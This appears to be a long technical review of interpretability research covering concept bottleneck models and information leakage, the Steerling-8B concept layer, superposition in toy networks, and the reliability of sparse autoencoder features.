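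The minimal model applies the limit to the slots themselves, while the binary models in Almudévar and colleagues' comparison round their scores only just before predicting the answer. The low accuracy on MPI3D shows that the binary models' final predictions used little outside information, but their activations before rounding still held 28.2% of it. Someone monitoring those activations could be misled even though the answer depended on the concepts alone.

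### Is leakage always harmful?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model designed to avoid leakage classified 47.6% of the bird species correctly using only 22 attributes. A second model, which also had a residual channel of 500 unlabelled activations for information outside the list, reached 73.3%. The two models identified the attributes about equally well.

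The leaky model was trained with an extra loss, which measured its error in predicting the species when every slot was set to its true value. This forces the second half of the model to respond properly to the labelled slots. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs that mattered most to each model, and the leaky and strict models shared 4.3 of the five on average. Two strict models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5. Without the extra loss, the leaky model shared only 2.0 with the strict one.

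Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the network keeps the information from outside the concepts that the task needs, and if each concept's contribution stays in the part of the representation that changes when someone corrects that concept. On this view, a leaky model that people can correct is more useful than one without leakage that is usually wrong. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) also accepts that extra information about the answer can be useful when the list of concepts is incomplete, but considers information about one concept in another's slot always undesirable.

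These results show that the labelled slots can still work when information leaks through the bottleneck. A person reading the slots may still be unable to follow the model's reasoning, because much of the information that raised accuracy from 47.6% to 73.3% is in unlabelled activations. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model's explanations are also partial when the concept list is incomplete, and that its answers are worse.

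Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, found that correcting only some concepts can increase the error of a model trained with the extra loss. This loss tests the model only after someone has corrected every concept, but a real user would probably correct just a few. They trained bird models on 80 lists of 50 attributes and corrected the attributes one at a time, in 512 random orders. With the extra loss, correcting all 50 lowered the average error slightly, but in 91.2% of the orders the error was at some point higher than before any corrections.

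Corrections did harm more often when the concept list was less complete. Verghese and colleagues think that changing one slot without changing the others creates combinations that the second half of the network was never trained on. They also proved that corrections can do unlimited harm even when the leakage is arbitrarily close to meeting both conditions for being benign.

Their remedy penalises the model during training whenever correcting one more concept makes its answer worse. This cut the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and lowered the average worst increase in error by 93%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Leakage therefore doesn't make corrections useless, but a model that passes the test with every slot corrected may still mislead someone who corrects only three.

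### The price of clean slots

The information that a clean bottleneck gives up has an exact size. If the slots hold the true concepts and nothing else, the model loses

I(Y;X|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C)

which is how much the image could still reveal about the answer to someone who already knew the concepts. A list is complete if this is zero. For a photograph that the listed attributes narrow down to a crow or a raven, the loss could be a whole bit. Adding an attribute that separates the two, such as the shape of the tail, would remove it.

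This explains why the accuracy lost by keeping slots clean varies so much between tasks. The loss was enormous on MPI3D, where the researchers had deliberately left out a fact that the model needed. On a set of animal photographs with 20 labelled attributes, the strongest penalty reduced accuracy only from 91.1% to 88.7%. Labels and a real limit on each slot can together produce concepts that are nearly exclusive and simply coded, with little loss of accuracy if the list of concepts is almost complete.

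The concepts came from the attribute labels, and the limit on bits only kept other information out. Without those labels, a bird model with an 8-bit bottleneck could assign each of the 200 species a number. That code would be sufficient for the task and far narrower than 112 attribute slots, but none of its units would need to represent a concept such as a black wing.

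## Language models with a built-in concept layer

A bird classifier can work with 112 attributes, but no list of concepts covers everything a language model needs, since it may have to write about tax law, football and protein folding in one conversation. Designers therefore give these models named slots for the concepts they can list and additional unlabelled capacity for the rest.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs describe the company's Steerling-8B, a language model with a built-in concept layer and 8 billion parameters. Earlier designs were much smaller. One used concepts that ChatGPT proposed for particular sets of reviews and news stories. Backpack language models give each word several readable "sense" vectors instead of named concepts, and PRISM builds each prediction from a few learned prototypes, each tied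 to a group of similar training examples.

### A library of 33,732 concepts

Guide Labs first had to identify the concepts in its training text. It split 6.6 million documents, including web pages, scientific papers and computer code, into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each. A language model tagged every chunk with short phrases describing its topic, purpose, tone and other features. This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.

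Many tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", meant nearly the same thing. A clustering algorithm sorted the 14 million tags into 80,000 groups, and a language model scored how well the tags in each group belonged together. The researchers dropped about 17,000 groups with low scores, had the language model name and describe the others, and merged near-duplicates. The final library has 33,732 concepts, 38% of them in science. A smaller network then labelled all 11 billion chunks of the training text with these concepts.

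A language model can write a convincing name for a meaningless group, so the researchers tested 100 of the concepts on people. For each concept c, they listed the words w with the highest "lift":

P(w|c) / P(w)

This is how many times more common a word is in chunks with the concept than in the text as a whole. Nine people saw only these words, suggested a name, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognisable concept. Of their ratings, 55% were 4 or 5, 27% were 3, and 17% were 1 or 2.

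Eight people then rated how well various names fitted the words for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. The library's names averaged 3.98, and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names of similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers picked them. The language model was at least as good as people at naming these groups of words. But 34 concepts are only 0.1% of the library, and the words came from the training text. The study also didn't test whether anything inside Steerling-8B matches the names.

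### How the model splits its hidden state

Steerling-8B writes in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts out blank, and the model fills in the tokens it is most confident about first. For every blank, the last transformer layer produces a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model passes h straight to the output layer, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score. Steerling-8B first rewrites it as a sum of three parts:

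h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, stands for known concepts, the ones in the library. A small network reads h and gives each concept i a strength kᵢ between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a learned direction Kᵢ in the space of hidden states. The model keeps the 32 strongest concepts and adds up their directions, each multiplied by its strength:

k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ

It computes û in the same way from the 128 strongest of 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains:

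ε = h − k̂ − û

The output layer computes the score of a token y as a weighted sum of the hidden state, with weights W_y. The score therefore splits into three parts as well:

score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Suppose the token "goalkeeper" gets a score of 10. The direction for the concept "football" would add 5 at full strength, so at a strength of 0.9 it contributes 4.5. The other known concepts might add 1, the unknown concepts 3 and the residual 1.5. These contributions add up to the whole score and can be calculated exactly, because the output layer only multiplies and adds.

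However, any way of dividing h would give contributions that add up exactly, even splitting it into three lists of random numbers that sum to h. Whether the 4.5 has to do with football depends on how the model learned that direction and its strength.

### What each loss does

Training mainly minimises the sum of four losses with equal weights:

- The language loss measures errors in predicting the hidden tokens.
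- The concept loss measures errors in detecting known concepts. The labels show only that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, so the model combines its strengths k_t at the chunk's hidden tokens into 1 − Π(1 − k_t). This is the probability that at least one of those tokens expresses the concept, if the tokens are independent.
- The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between û and what is left of h after subtracting the correctly labelled known concepts. It teaches the unknown concepts to take up what the known ones leave, which shrinks the residual.
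- The independence loss penalises correlation between k̂ and û, so that the two parts don't encode the same information.

For much of training, the program also sometimes replaced the model's own concept strengths with the correct labels, to limit leakage. In small test models, the researchers compared making this replacement half of the time with phasing it out. They had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well the tokens that each direction favours match the concept's name. The average rating reached about 3.7 when replacement continued and about 2.6 when it was phased out, while the models' language ability was the same. Learning to predict text therefore did little to keep these directions close to their human names.

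### What the concept layer costs

To measure how much the layer hurts performance, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without it at several levels of compute. They say these levels span three orders of magnitude, but the budgets they list for models with the layer differ by a factor of only about 30. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these budgets.

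As compute grew, errors fell at about the same rate with or without the layer. If anything, they fell slightly faster with it, probably because the library takes up a smaller share of larger models. It accounts for about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. A curve fitted to the small models predicted a language loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72.

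The full-size model, Steerling-8B, averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size from other developers, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged 57.8%. The paper's claim that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of its peers is based on these averages. It beat Llama 2 and DeepSeek 7B but trailed the other four by 8 to 16 percentage points. The gap was wider after training to follow instructions, with Steerling-8B averaging 33.6% on six benchmarks and five peers averaging 45.4%. The peers differed in training data as well as compute, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the gap is due to the concept layer.

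### Did larger models become more interpretable?

The paper's four interpretability measures all improved with compute in the small models. Larger models were better at detecting concepts and at keeping the known and unknown parts separate, while more training text mainly improved the match between directions and names. The table gives the figures for Steerling-8B after its main training, after a shorter second stage, and after training to follow instructions.

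| Measure | Better if | Main training | Second stage | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Dependence between known and unknown parts | Lower | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Share of scores from known and unknown concepts | Higher | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Match between directions and names (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

A concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence of accurate concept detection, because almost all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given chunk. If a chunk has about eight of them, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would score about 0.0022. *Steerling-8B*, Guide Labs' announcement of the model, reports a more informative score of 0.962 for detecting known concepts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

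The dependence between the two parts was harder to predict. For the second stage, a forecast from compute alone gave 2.16, and one from parameter and training-token counts gave 0.62. The actual value was 1.55, better than the first forecast and worse than the second. Instruction training then raised the dependence to 2.86.

The residual accounts for the remaining 12.4% of the scores after the second stage and 10.7% after instruction training. The paper gives one combined share for known and unknown concepts, so it doesn't show how much of each prediction comes from concepts with human names.

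This measure also adds up the absolute values of the contributions. If the known concepts add 5 to a token's score, the unknown ones subtract 4 and the residual adds 1, the two groups of concepts together get a share of 90%, even though their net effect is 1, the same as the residual's.

### Is it still a bottleneck?

The concept layer in Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* splits the hidden state h into concepts and a residual. Adding the residual back gives h̄ = h, so the output layer receives exactly the same hidden state as it would without the concept layer. The paper describes the layer as a bottleneck that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts", but it is a bottleneck only if the residual is left out.

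Training randomly drops the residual, at a rate of 10% in the main training and 30% later, so that the model learns not to depend on it. Guide Labs reported that removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Training without a residual from the start hurt performance more. In small test models, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, levelled off at about 31% without the residual, compared with 36% with it and 25% for guessing.

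Without the residual, the concept layer would limit how much information could pass. Choosing 32 of 33,732 known concepts conveys at most about 364 bits, and choosing 128 of 101,196 unknown ones conveys at most about 1,412 bits, not counting the concepts' strengths. The unknown concepts could therefore carry almost four times as much information as the known ones.

Guide Labs interprets an unknown concept by looking at the tokens its direction promotes most strongly. Its *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents a sample of 50 unknown concepts, which is too few to tell what share of all 101,196 would be recognisable to people. Madsen and colleagues argue that the layer avoids superposition because every concept has its own learned direction. But the 33,732 directions for known concepts have to overlap in 4,096 dimensions, and the model fits all its directions for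 unknown concepts into 256 dimensions.

The concept layer's position matters at least as much as its width. It comes after the last transformer layer, so nearly all the model's processing happens before it, and the earlier layers exchange information between tokens without going through it. The concept strengths might show why "goalkeeper" scored higher than "teacher", but not how the earlier layers detected that the sentence was about football.

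A forum post about the model, also called *Steerling-8B*, raised a related objection. Training the strengths to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. At the last step, the concepts do have an effect. If you change a concept's strength and hold everything else fixed, including the residual, the scores change by exactly the amount the formula gives. Recalculating the residual would cancel the change.

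Effects on longer passages were less precise. Guide Labs steers the model by adding a concept's direction to the hidden states in earlier layers. After the main training, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered. They link this problem to rarer concepts. They then trained the model to respond to steering. A language model judge gave the steered text 1.25 out of 2 for expressing the concept and 1.06 for quality. Before this extra training, describing the concept in the prompt had scored 0.91 and 1.59, so steering expressed the concept more strongly but produced worse text.

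### What a residual does to corrections

Correcting a model's concepts can be useless if the model has an open residual. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) tested this on image models. With only 22 bird attributes, a model with 20 unlabelled residual units was more accurate than one without them (68.2% against 49.0%), as Espinosa Zarlenga had also found.

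In the design they propose, correcting a concept also updates the residual. For each image, the model predicts how the scores of its concepts and residual units vary together. With a single concept score c and a single residual score r, correcting c changes the expected value of r by

Δr = Cov(r,c) / Var(c) × Δc

If the covariance is half the variance, raising c by 2 raises r by 1. When a birdwatcher confirms that a wing is black, residual units that correlate with black wings also change.

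This was not enough for a wide residual. With 500 residual units, the model detected the attributes about as well as before, but correcting them left accuracy almost unchanged because the answer hardly depended on them. Corrections worked again once training included the extra loss, which is computed with every attribute set to its true value. Corrections can therefore be useful in a model with a residual, but the model has to be trained to use them.

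Steerling-8B's independence loss pushes known and unknown concepts to be uncorrelated, whereas Marcou and colleagues want a residual that adds new information while still depending partly on the concepts. Uncorrelated parts make it easier to separate the contributions of known and unknown concepts. But if the loss succeeds, correcting a known concept gives no indication of how the unknown ones should change.

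### When a missing concept conflicts with the known ones

Leaving a concept off the list can also distort the concepts that are on it. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who believes the Earth is flat and knows two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. This person expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But a diver descending towards the Earth's centre gets closer to both poles, and the two concepts can be reconciled only by adding a third, depth.

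An unknown concept "frustrates" two known ones if the signs of the three pairwise relationships multiply to a negative. The two distances move in opposite directions, and each shrinks as depth grows, so all three relationships are negative and their product is too.

Parisini and colleagues look for frustration in a network by comparing the directions of labelled concepts with directions that a sparse autoencoder finds in the same activations. They give more weight to directions that could change the answer when a classifier is nearly undecided. In simulations, this weighted measure detected frustration, but the ordinary angles between directions did not.

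They also worked out what a missing concept costs in a simplified model with a yes-or-no answer. The best accuracy that the known concepts allow is

½ + (1/π) arctan √(S/N)

where S is the variation in the underlying score that the known concepts can predict, and N is the rest. If the two are equal, the best accuracy is 75%. A missing concept that works against the known ones can reduce S. In 600 simulated datasets, frustration made concept bottleneck models less accurate, both at the task and at predicting the known concepts. An unrestricted network did about as well with frustration as it did when the missing concept reinforced the known ones.

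The researchers tested the method on two real-data tasks, detecting sarcasm in 28,000 headlines and telling gulls from terns. For sarcasm, the known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the missing one was the intensity of the sentiment. Adding intensity as a labelled concept reduced the frustration between the other two, and adding a missing wing pattern had the same effect in the bird task. This evidence is thin, because both results only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049) and the researchers chose the missing concepts themselves. They have therefore not shown that the method can find a concept nobody had thought of.

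Parisini and colleagues object to the common assumption that a network's own concepts are valuable only when they are unrelated to human ones. Steerling-8B's independence loss builds in a version of that assumption. If depth were missing from the model's library, the loss would push the unknown concepts to encode only the part of depth that the distances to the poles could not predict. A person would probably find that remainder harder to recognise than depth itself.

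## Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Steerling-8B's concept directions have to overlap because it has far more concepts than dimensions. Ordinary networks have the same shortage of dimensions, and their features have no labels. The strongest mechanical objection to the conjecture is that a network passing many features through few activations may keep most of them by mixing them together, which would make narrower layers harder to interpret.

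Many activations in trained networks are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) explains why this is a problem by comparing a network's activations to a computer program's memory. A reverse engineer can follow a program because its memory divides into variables that they can understand one at a time. If a network's activations don't divide up similarly, there may be too many combinations for anyone to understand.

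### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks that show how this mixing arises. The input x is a list of feature values. Each value is usually zero, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter one, h, and tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

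Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature, and b is an adjustable constant for each output. Training minimises the squared error of each feature, weighted by its importance.

With five features and two dimensions, the network represents more features when each is active less often. If the features are always active, it gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. If each feature is zero 80% of the time, it keeps four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it keeps all five, arranged as a pentagon.

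When the features are equally important and each is active 5% of the time, the pentagon is regular, so neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network measures how far h points along that feature's direction. Suppose feature 1 has the value 1, the others are zero, every direction has length 1 and b is zero. The readings are then the cosines of the angles:

| Feature | Angle from feature 1 | Reading | After ReLU |
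|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 5 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 and 4 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 |

ReLU removes the negative readings, which leaves a false signal of 0.31 for each neighbour. The trained networks reduce these false signals with a slightly negative b. A b negative enough to cancel them would also weaken the readings of faintly active features.

If the first of the two activations in h lies along feature 1, it responds to all five features, and the second responds to four. The five features change the first activation by 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, and the second by 0, 0.95, 0.59, −0.59 and −0.95. A layer with five activations could have given each feature its own, so the narrower layer here is harder to interpret one activation at a time.

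Each of the five features has its own direction, and all five can still be decoded if few are active at once. But the directions overlap, so a reading of 0.31 along one feature's direction could come from that feature at low strength or from a neighbour at full strength.

Units can also be polysemantic when a layer has enough room to give each feature its own unit. Elhage and colleagues point out that if a layer applies no nonlinear function to its individual activations, nothing encourages features to align with them. Such a layer could spread two features across the same two activations.

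### When mixing beats dropping

The simplest case has two equally important features and a single activation. Let p be the probability that each feature is active. The network can store one feature perfectly and always guess the average value of the other, which gives an expected squared error of

p/3 − p²/4

Alternatively, it can store the difference between the two, so that positive values stand for the first feature and negative values for the second. This works perfectly unless both are active. If their values are 0.9 and 0.5, the activation is 0.4, and the network rebuilds them as 0.4 and 0. Each is too low by 0.5, the smaller of the two original values. The expected error is

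p²/3

Mixing is therefore better whenever p is below 4/7. When each feature is active 5% of the time, dropping one causes about 19 times as much error as mixing them. For the pentagon with b = 0, a similar calculation gives a total error of about 0.02, compared with 0.05 for keeping two features and dropping three.

Many real features are at least this rare. Elhage and colleagues note that most parts of an image don't contain a dog's head, and most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King. Rare features also need few bits. Encoding whether a feature is active takes only 0.29 bits on average if it is active 5% of the time, so the pentagon's five features need about 1.4 bits in total. A boundary that is narrow in bits can therefore carry many rare features, and may mix them.

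The toy networks tended to use perpendicular directions for features that occur together and opposite directions for features that never do. Features that rarely occur together interfere least when they share a unit, which may be why polysemantic units look so strange to people. If two features usually occur together and there isn't room for both, the network stores only their sum. Compression can then erase a distinction that people make, such as the one between a dog's ears and its fur.

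Larger spaces have much more room for overlapping directions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found strong superposition in four families of open language models. In their theory, the squared overlap between directions is inversely proportional to the layer's width. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that Liu, Liu and Gore treated tokens as the features and measured overlaps where the models compute their output scores. Their results are good evidence that models use overlapping directions, but they don't show what features the earlier layers contain.

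*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) reports that widening a network can reduce interference and improve performance even when the number of weights stays the same.

### Codes spread across neurons

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, offer a different account of the mixing, which they call feature channel coding. Each feature has a code of several neurons, and one neuron can belong to several codes. All the neurons in a feature's code receive the inputs needed to compute that feature and do the same calculation.

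In one example, a network has to detect whether x₃ and x₆ are both 1. The code consists of neurons 4 and 10, which both compute ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1). The result is 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise.

If neuron 4 also belonged to the code for "x₂ and x₄ are both 1", it would add up x₂, x₃, x₄ and x₆ and subtract 1. It would then be active when only x₂ and x₃ were 1, even though neither condition holds. But neuron 10 would stay at 0, so the next layer could still tell that x₃ and x₆ were not both 1. Someone looking only at neuron 4 would find a confusing mixture, even though neurons 4 and 10 together have a simple meaning.

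A layer can hold many more features when they share neurons. Ten neurons form only five pairs if no neuron is shared, but 45 if the pairs can overlap. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes an earlier construction by Adler and Shavit in which the number of features a layer can compute grows almost as fast as the square of its number of neurons.

Adler and colleagues found these codes in small networks trained on logical formulas, much more often than expected by chance. For some networks, they could work out the whole computation from the weights alone. When they made the formulas more complicated, the codes eventually no longer fit and accuracy broke down. The networks didn't seem to have another method.

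Most of these networks had a single hidden layer, and the researchers chose the formulas, so they knew what kind of features to look for. The results still show that a layer of polysemantic neurons can compute simple, exact concepts, though a person needs the right decoder to read them.

### A wide code with few active units

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to build that decoder for networks whose features nobody knows in advance. An SAE is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations x of one layer. It computes a code z and uses it to rebuild the activations:

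z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the SAE's dictionary, a list of directions that might stand for features. The function f sets most of the units in z to zero. The standard loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises active units. *Position* (2025) contrasts this with an ordinary autoencoder, which compresses its input by having few units. An SAE can have many more units than the layer it reads, but only a few of them can be active at a time. For the pentagon, it could have five units, one for each direction, with thresholds high enough that a reading of 0.31 does not activate them.

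*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ways researchers have tried to limit the active units.

| Variant | How it limits activity |
|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | Adds the second term of the loss, which also makes active units weaker than they should be |
| Gated | Decides separately whether a unit is active and how strongly |
| TopK | Keeps the k strongest units for each input |
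| BatchTopK | Shares out the active units among a group of inputs, so complicated inputs can use more |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each unit |

JumpReLU SAEs have the best reported reconstruction at a given number of active units, but better reconstruction doesn't reliably improve results on other tests. In poorly tuned SAEs, 10% to 50% of the units are almost never active. A related tool, the transcoder, predicts a component's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single set of activations.

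An SAE is an unusual bottleneck because it has many units, but only a few are active for any given input. Researchers also add it after the original network has been trained, so nothing in that training had to pass through the SAE's code, and the network keeps using its own activations.

### The shortest description

The number of active units is an imperfect measure of how much an SAE compresses. It can always fall if the dictionary grows, until each possible activation has its own entry and only one unit is ever active. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed counting bits instead. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend as SAE codes, followed by the decoder that turns the codes back into activations, and choose the SAE that needs the shortest message for a given level of error. The friend needs the decoder only once, so with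 enough data the codes make up nearly all of the message. For each token, an upper limit on the length of the code is roughly

L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

where L₀ is the number of active units, D is the size of the dictionary and B is the number of bits needed for each unit's strength.

For one SAE trained on GPT-2, an early language model, L₀ is 65, D is 25,000 and B is 7, so the message takes about 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 of the layer's activations directly, also at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with an entry for every possible 128-token passage needs only one active unit, but identifying that unit takes 1,999 bits and its value takes 7, for a total of 2,006. (The paper gives 13,993, which is 7 multiplied by 1,999 instead of added to it.) The ordinary SAE has the shortest message of the three, but the comparison favours it because it reconstructs only 93% of the variation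 in the activations, while the other two codes lose almost nothing.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested what kind of features this criterion selects by training SAEs of different sizes, all with the same reconstruction error, on images of handwritten digits. Small SAEs with many active units learned tiny fragments of digits. Large SAEs with few active units learned nearly whole digits, much like memorised examples. The SAE with the shortest messages was in between, and its features looked like pen strokes that could belong to several digits. The result is encouraging, but the researchers judged the features by eye, on one simple set of images.

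The criterion also gives a reason to keep concepts separate. Suppose 10% of images contain something red, and 10% contain a circle. A dictionary could have two entries, "red" and "circle", or three, "red circle", "red but not a circle" and "a circle but not red". The three-entry dictionary always has fewer active units on average. But if colour and shape are independent, the three-entry dictionary takes 0.95 bits per image and the two-entry dictionary takes 0.94, so the criterion slightly favours separate concepts. If 8% of images contain red circles, so that the two usually go together, the three-entry dictionary takes only 0.69 bits, while the two-entry dictionary still takes 0.94.

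The shortest description therefore depends on which features occur together in the data, and people may divide things up differently. Ayonrinde and colleagues accept that brevity isn't enough for interpretability, so they also require that each feature can be understood without knowing which others are active. Neither requirement ensures that features match concepts people have or could learn, so a useful pattern that no one recognises could still become a feature.

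### The evidence for readable features

The first SAEs for language models had units that responded to things like DNA sequences and legal terms. Researchers have since trained SAEs on much larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends the method to networks that process images.

SAEs have too many units for people to check them all, so language models usually do it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gave one copy of GPT-4o-mini up to 15 pieces of text that strongly activated a unit and had it write a short description of what they had in common. Another copy used the description to predict which of 100 other pieces of text would activate the unit. For an ordinary SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, the predictions averaged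 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is strong evidence that many SAE units respond to patterns people can describe. It doesn't show that the original network uses those patterns, or that they would appear in another SAE.

### Different dictionaries from the same activations

If SAEs discover a network's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights. They paired the units of two SAEs as closely as possible and counted a feature as shared if both its reading direction and its dictionary direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's.

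Only 42% of the features were shared on Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, with a larger dictionary of 131,000 units. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in one appeared in none of the others. Some of these unmatched features were easy to describe, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a readable feature can be an accident of one training run. SAEs trained with the older penalty on active units were more consistent than TopK SAEs.

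Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined which features fail to reappear. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, and on average a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another SAE. Most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. The average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures. The smaller dictionaries may have contributed to this, since Paulo and Belrose had also found more overlap between smaller dictionaries.

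GPT-2's predictions depended mostly on the stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the rebuilt activations and measured how much worse GPT-2 became at predicting the next token. Removing unstable features made it only slightly worse, even when they removed four times as many to compensate for these features being active less often. Unstable features also tended to be simpler. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of them but only 11% of stable ones, which more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

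The directions of the unstable features changed from one SAE to the next, but together they covered nearly the same part of the activation space, so they weren't just noise. Each SAE had apparently divided the same region differently. The β-VAE has a similar problem, since the data can determine a space without determining its axes.

### The case for atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the strongest recent case that there is a right way to divide activation space into features. They assume that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K features from a fixed dictionary, and that the features' directions don't overlap too much. They prove that if every combination of K features occurs in enough variety, any smaller dictionary that describes all the activations exactly must use at least 2K features for some of them.

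Their example is a person who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word makes that scene easier to describe, but describing a tree on its own would take something like "sidewalktree" plus "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better for a variety of scenes.

The theory predicts that small SAEs will find the most common features, and that larger ones will keep these and add rarer ones. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 units on two embedding models, which turn a piece of text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-unit SAE had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the overlap was mostly 0% and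 never more than 15%.

These results are hard to explain if SAE features are arbitrary, but "match" is a loose term. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees, so two matching directions may differ considerably. The activations were also the models' final summaries of a text, which may not resemble the messages between two parts of a network.

A polysemantic unit in one of the smaller SAE dictionaries responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest dictionary had separate units for these. Having fewer entries forced the smaller SAE to mix features, just as having fewer dimensions forces a network to mix them.

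### Readable features without training

Readable SAE features may also come from the text instead of the network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. They had a language model describe a sample of units from each SAE, then tested how well the descriptions predicted which tokens activated the units.

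The scores for random and trained models were often similar, especially for the larger models. The random models can't do anything useful with language, so their readable features couldn't have come from learning. When Heap and colleagues, as a control, gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared, scores fell almost to chance.

One explanation, suggested by the control, is that even a random network passes on information about which word it received, and an SAE can recover that information. A unit active only for the word "short" is very easy to describe. In the random models, units tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained models, units responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as they would if the network had learned more abstract features.

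Other comparisons were more favourable to SAEs. In one-layer transformers, description scores did separate trained models from random ones. For a model trained on chess games, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure than from a random version. Heap and colleagues think chess differs because useful ideas, such as a knight fork, aren't necessarily rare patterns in the input. In text, many concepts have their own rare words, so an SAE can find readable features without relying much on what the network has learned.

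### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. In their most successful version, each dictionary direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. On Gemma-2-2B, these SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones on readability (0.87 vs 0.90), finding a known concept with a single unit (0.69 vs 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 vs 0.72). Dictionaries that training has changed only partly can therefore score well on standard tests.

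But the directions in this version were only partly random, since each could still turn by up to 37 degrees. With the directions completely fixed, one type of SAE explained only 58% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for the fully trained version. For another type, the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6, so learning the directions clearly helps. Finding a concept with a single unit was the weakest test, because completely random directions sometimes did as well as trained ones. With 73,728 units to choose from, one is likely to match a concept by luck.

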